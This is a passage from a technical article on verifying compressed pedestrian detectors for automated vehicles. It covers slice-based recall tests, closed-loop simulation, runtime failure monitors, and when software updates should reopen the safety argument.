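Overall recall fell from 97.7% to 97.1%, so the compressed network would pass a test that allowed an average drop of one point. It still fails the rules in the table in two cases. For partly hidden pedestrians, it does slightly better than the baseline, but neither network reaches the required 95%. Comparison with the baseline alone would have missed this failure. Beyond 30 metres, the compressed network meets the recall requirement but loses more than the margin allows, which fresh validation alone would not have shown.

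A compressed network that meets its requirement may not need to match the baseline if nothing else in the car depends on the baseline's behaviour. But if engineers tuned the car's gentle early braking to the baseline's detections at 50 metres, losing detections at that distance matters. A developer who thinks the comparison is unnecessary for a slice should say so before the test.

The network has to pass all eight checks. If it is truly unacceptable in one slice, it has at most about a 5% chance of passing overall, however many slices there are. However, requiring every check to pass also makes a good network more likely to fail. If a good network had a 95% chance of passing each check and the checks were independent, it would pass all eight only 66% of the time. The developer therefore needs more data per slice than the margin formula gives for a single test.

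Suppose the compressed network misses 274 pedestrians in the test that the original network detected, 54 of them less than 30 metres away. Reviewers watch each recording and note how long the miss lasted and where the person was heading. They also look for what the missed people have in common. If 15 of the 22 newly missed at night wore dark coats, reviewers add "dark coats at night" as a new slice. This slice needs new test data, because results on the original data will look bad when the slice was defined from the misses in that data.

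**Stress and closed-loop tests.** Engineers repeat the comparison on degraded images, then run the 54 close cases and a broader set of scenes in closed-loop simulation with each network. The simulations matter because the car acts on a series of frames rather than on single ones. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a detector with 80% accuracy per frame in a car that counts a pedestrian as present if the detector finds them in most frames of a short series. With five frames and independent errors, the car would find 94% of pedestrians. If compression left the detector finding four out of five pedestrians in every frame and the fifth in none, accuracy per frame would still be 80%, but the car would find only 80% of pedestrians.

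At ten frames a second, one chip processes a million test frames in about 28 hours, so it is practical to run the whole test set on the vehicle's hardware. This is the simplest way to support the claim that AMLAS leaves open. Engineers should also save the quantized network's outputs from the development computer for the two-step comparison described earlier.

Under the decision rule, the network goes into the car only if every slice passes both checks, no newly missed person would probably have been hit, and the network causes no simulated collision that the baseline avoided. The rule also needs a limit on false alarms. Otherwise, the developer could raise recall beyond 30 metres by lowering the confidence threshold until the car brakes for shadows.

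Even under a strict rule, an unacceptable network can pass by luck if engineers submit enough versions. If ten unacceptable versions each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. AMLAS reduces this risk by keeping the verification data away from the development team. Engineers should choose among compressed versions using their own test data and submit only one for verification. If it fails, the next version needs fresh verification data or a stricter threshold.

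### Protecting selected images during compression

The developer in the example still has to recover the lost detections beyond 30 metres. Keeping sensitive layers at 16 bits might be enough. A more targeted idea is to choose images that matter and make the compression software protect the network's performance on them. Zbeeb, Salman and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Deep Neural Networks using Safety-Guided Self Compression*, call these images a preservation set. Their software compresses the network during training by minimizing

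total loss = prediction error + α × (sum of absolute weights) + γ × (average bits) + λ × (error on the preservation set)

The second and third terms push weights towards zero and reduce the number of bits, while the last penalises changes that worsen performance on the chosen images. The factors α, γ and λ set the balance between the terms. If performance on the preservation set falls below a threshold, the software gives the affected parts of the network more bits again.

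The team used 10% of the training images as the preservation set for their image classifier. They picked images on which the network was uncertain, added images with important visual features, and grouped similar ones to keep the set varied. For driving, engineers could instead choose images of distant pedestrians, wheelchair users and people at night.

The published tests are too small to show whether this would work. They used a small classifier for handwritten digits and a small language model trained on a list of names.

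| Version of the digit classifier | Accuracy | Size in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.6% | 326,192 |
| Ordinary quantization | 97.0% | 210,404 |
| With a preservation set | 99.5% | 214,730 |

In their abstract, Zbeeb and colleagues report a gain over the original of up to 2.5%, but the classifier gained 0.9 points over the original and 2.5 points over ordinary quantization. The compression was also mild. The protected classifier kept 66% of its original size, whereas converting 32-bit weights to INT8 leaves about 25%. The protected language model was 19% larger than the one with ordinary quantization, so its better result may partly reflect the extra memory. The paper does not include per-class accuracy or the number of newly wrong answers, so even on digits it is unclear what the set protected.

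The method would also need changes to suit a detector. Error on the preservation set is an average, so the network could stop detecting one wheelchair user and start detecting another without the error rising. A limit on the error for each image or each slice would be stricter. Like training images, the images that guided the compression can't serve as independent evidence.

### Monitors that read the network's internal signals

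A vehicle can also check for failures while it drives. Hawkins and colleagues call for monitoring a network's internal states as well as its outputs. But a monitor trained on the baseline's internal states may not work on the compressed network, so its test results from the baseline don't apply there.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind for the YOLOv8 detector. The monitor takes values from three of the detector's internal layers and a summary of the same image from DINO, a large general-purpose vision network. It learns to turn each input into a vector of 64 numbers, so that the two vectors point in similar directions when the detector has found everyone in the image. If their similarity falls below 0.843, the monitor rejects the image as unsafe. The team set this threshold so that the monitor would wrongly reject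 5% of images on which the detector had missed nobody.

On everyday photographs, the detector found 64.3% of all people, and 84.5% of the people in images the monitor accepted. The second figure excludes people in rejected images, so a vehicle would still need a safe response to a rejection, such as slowing down. In rain, snow and fog, the improvement was smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%. In unfamiliar visual styles, the average rose from 29.1% without the monitor to 34.2% with it, although the paper's conclusion gives 85% for these styles too.

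Zimmermann and colleagues kept the detector fixed throughout and tested no compressed version. Compression could affect such a monitor in several ways:

- The training labels record which people the original detector missed. The compressed detector misses different people, so some labels become wrong.
- Rounding shifts the internal values. An image with a similarity of 0.850 could drop to 0.840 and trigger a false alarm, or an unsafe image could rise above the threshold.
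- Structured pruning can remove channels that the monitor expects as input.
- A compiler may merge layers, so that the values the monitor needs no longer exist separately on the chip.

Suppose a monitor catches 60% of the baseline's misses. In the first invented test set, the baseline missed 500 pedestrians, so 200 were missed without a warning. The compressed network missed 510, of whom 360 were also missed by the baseline and 150 were new. If the monitor still catches 60% of the 360 but only 20% of the 150, 264 pedestrians are missed without a warning. That is 32% more than with the baseline, although the compressed network misses only 2% more pedestrians overall.

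To re-test the monitor, engineers run the compressed detector on the chip, relabel the images according to its misses, and measure false alarms separately from misses the monitor fails to flag. They should report people missed only after compression as a separate figure. Resetting the threshold may be enough if all similarities have shifted alike; otherwise the monitor needs retraining. DINO is slow, and Zimmermann and colleagues suggest compressing this general-purpose network to save time, which would require repeating the same tests.

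### When to reopen the argument

Car makers increasingly build, test and release software in small, frequent steps, a practice called continuous integration and delivery (CI/CD). A detector may go through dozens of builds before release and more afterwards. In their master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and researchers about fitting ISO/PAS 8800 into CI/CD.

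In the standard's example lifecycle, developers repeatedly check whether the assurance argument is still valid and return to earlier stages if it is not. The interviews suggest that this is hard to sustain. One participant said that compiling a safety case for each of thousands of updates makes no sense, and another warned that the automated tools may themselves introduce errors. The thesis also cites an earlier finding that updating a safety case for a single bug fix can take more than two weeks, which is too slow for a team that builds weekly. These are reported experiences, mostly from Sweden, and the thesis includes no observation of real development pipelines.

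The thesis doesn't specify which changes should reopen the argument. The triggers below are inferences from the experiments described earlier.

| Change | Why the old results may not apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New calibration images | New number ranges change individual detections | Slice tests, item-by-item comparison, review of new misses, closed-loop and monitor tests |
| New compiler version or settings | Different rounding, merged layers or new bugs | Output comparison and timing; if any output differs, everything in the first row |
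| New chip | Different arithmetic, timing and response to memory faults | Everything in the first row, plus timing and the hardware-fault analysis |
| New confidence threshold | Different boxes reach the vehicle's software | Recall, false alarms and closed-loop tests |
| Retrained or redesigned baseline | All evidence about the old baseline is in doubt | The whole argument |

If a compiler update leaves all of the network's outputs exactly the same on the full test set, including long recordings, the developer can reasonably keep the earlier accuracy results. Matching outputs are strong evidence that the update did not affect accuracy, but not proof, since a bug may appear only on an input outside the test set. New calibration images change the network itself, so the developer needs to measure its accuracy again.

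Automation can make most of this repeated work routine. In the second round of interviews, participants considered checks against fixed requirements better suited to automation than judgements about real-world safety, and they wanted a person to remain accountable for every task they discussed. For a compressed detector, the build system could run the slice tests and comparisons overnight, and the next morning reviewers could examine the cases where the detector newly missed a person.

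Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld recommend reducing the number of product variants. Compression makes this more pressing because each combination of chip, compiler and camera can need its own quantized network. Three chips, two compiler versions and four cameras give 24 combinations. The million-frame test takes 28 hours for each combination, so a single test bench would need four weeks to test them all.

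For updates to vehicles already in service, AMLAS includes shadow deployment as an option. The car continues to use the released detector's output while the new build processes the same images without controlling anything, and engineers collect the frames on which the two disagree. The car needs enough spare computing power to run both, and compression is often meant to save that power, so this may be practical only on a few test vehicles.

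Small losses can accumulate when developers compare each build only with the previous one. If each build may lose half a point of recall, six builds in a row can lose a total of three points without failing a check. Developers can prevent this by comparing every build with the same reference network and changing that reference only when they validate a new one from scratch.
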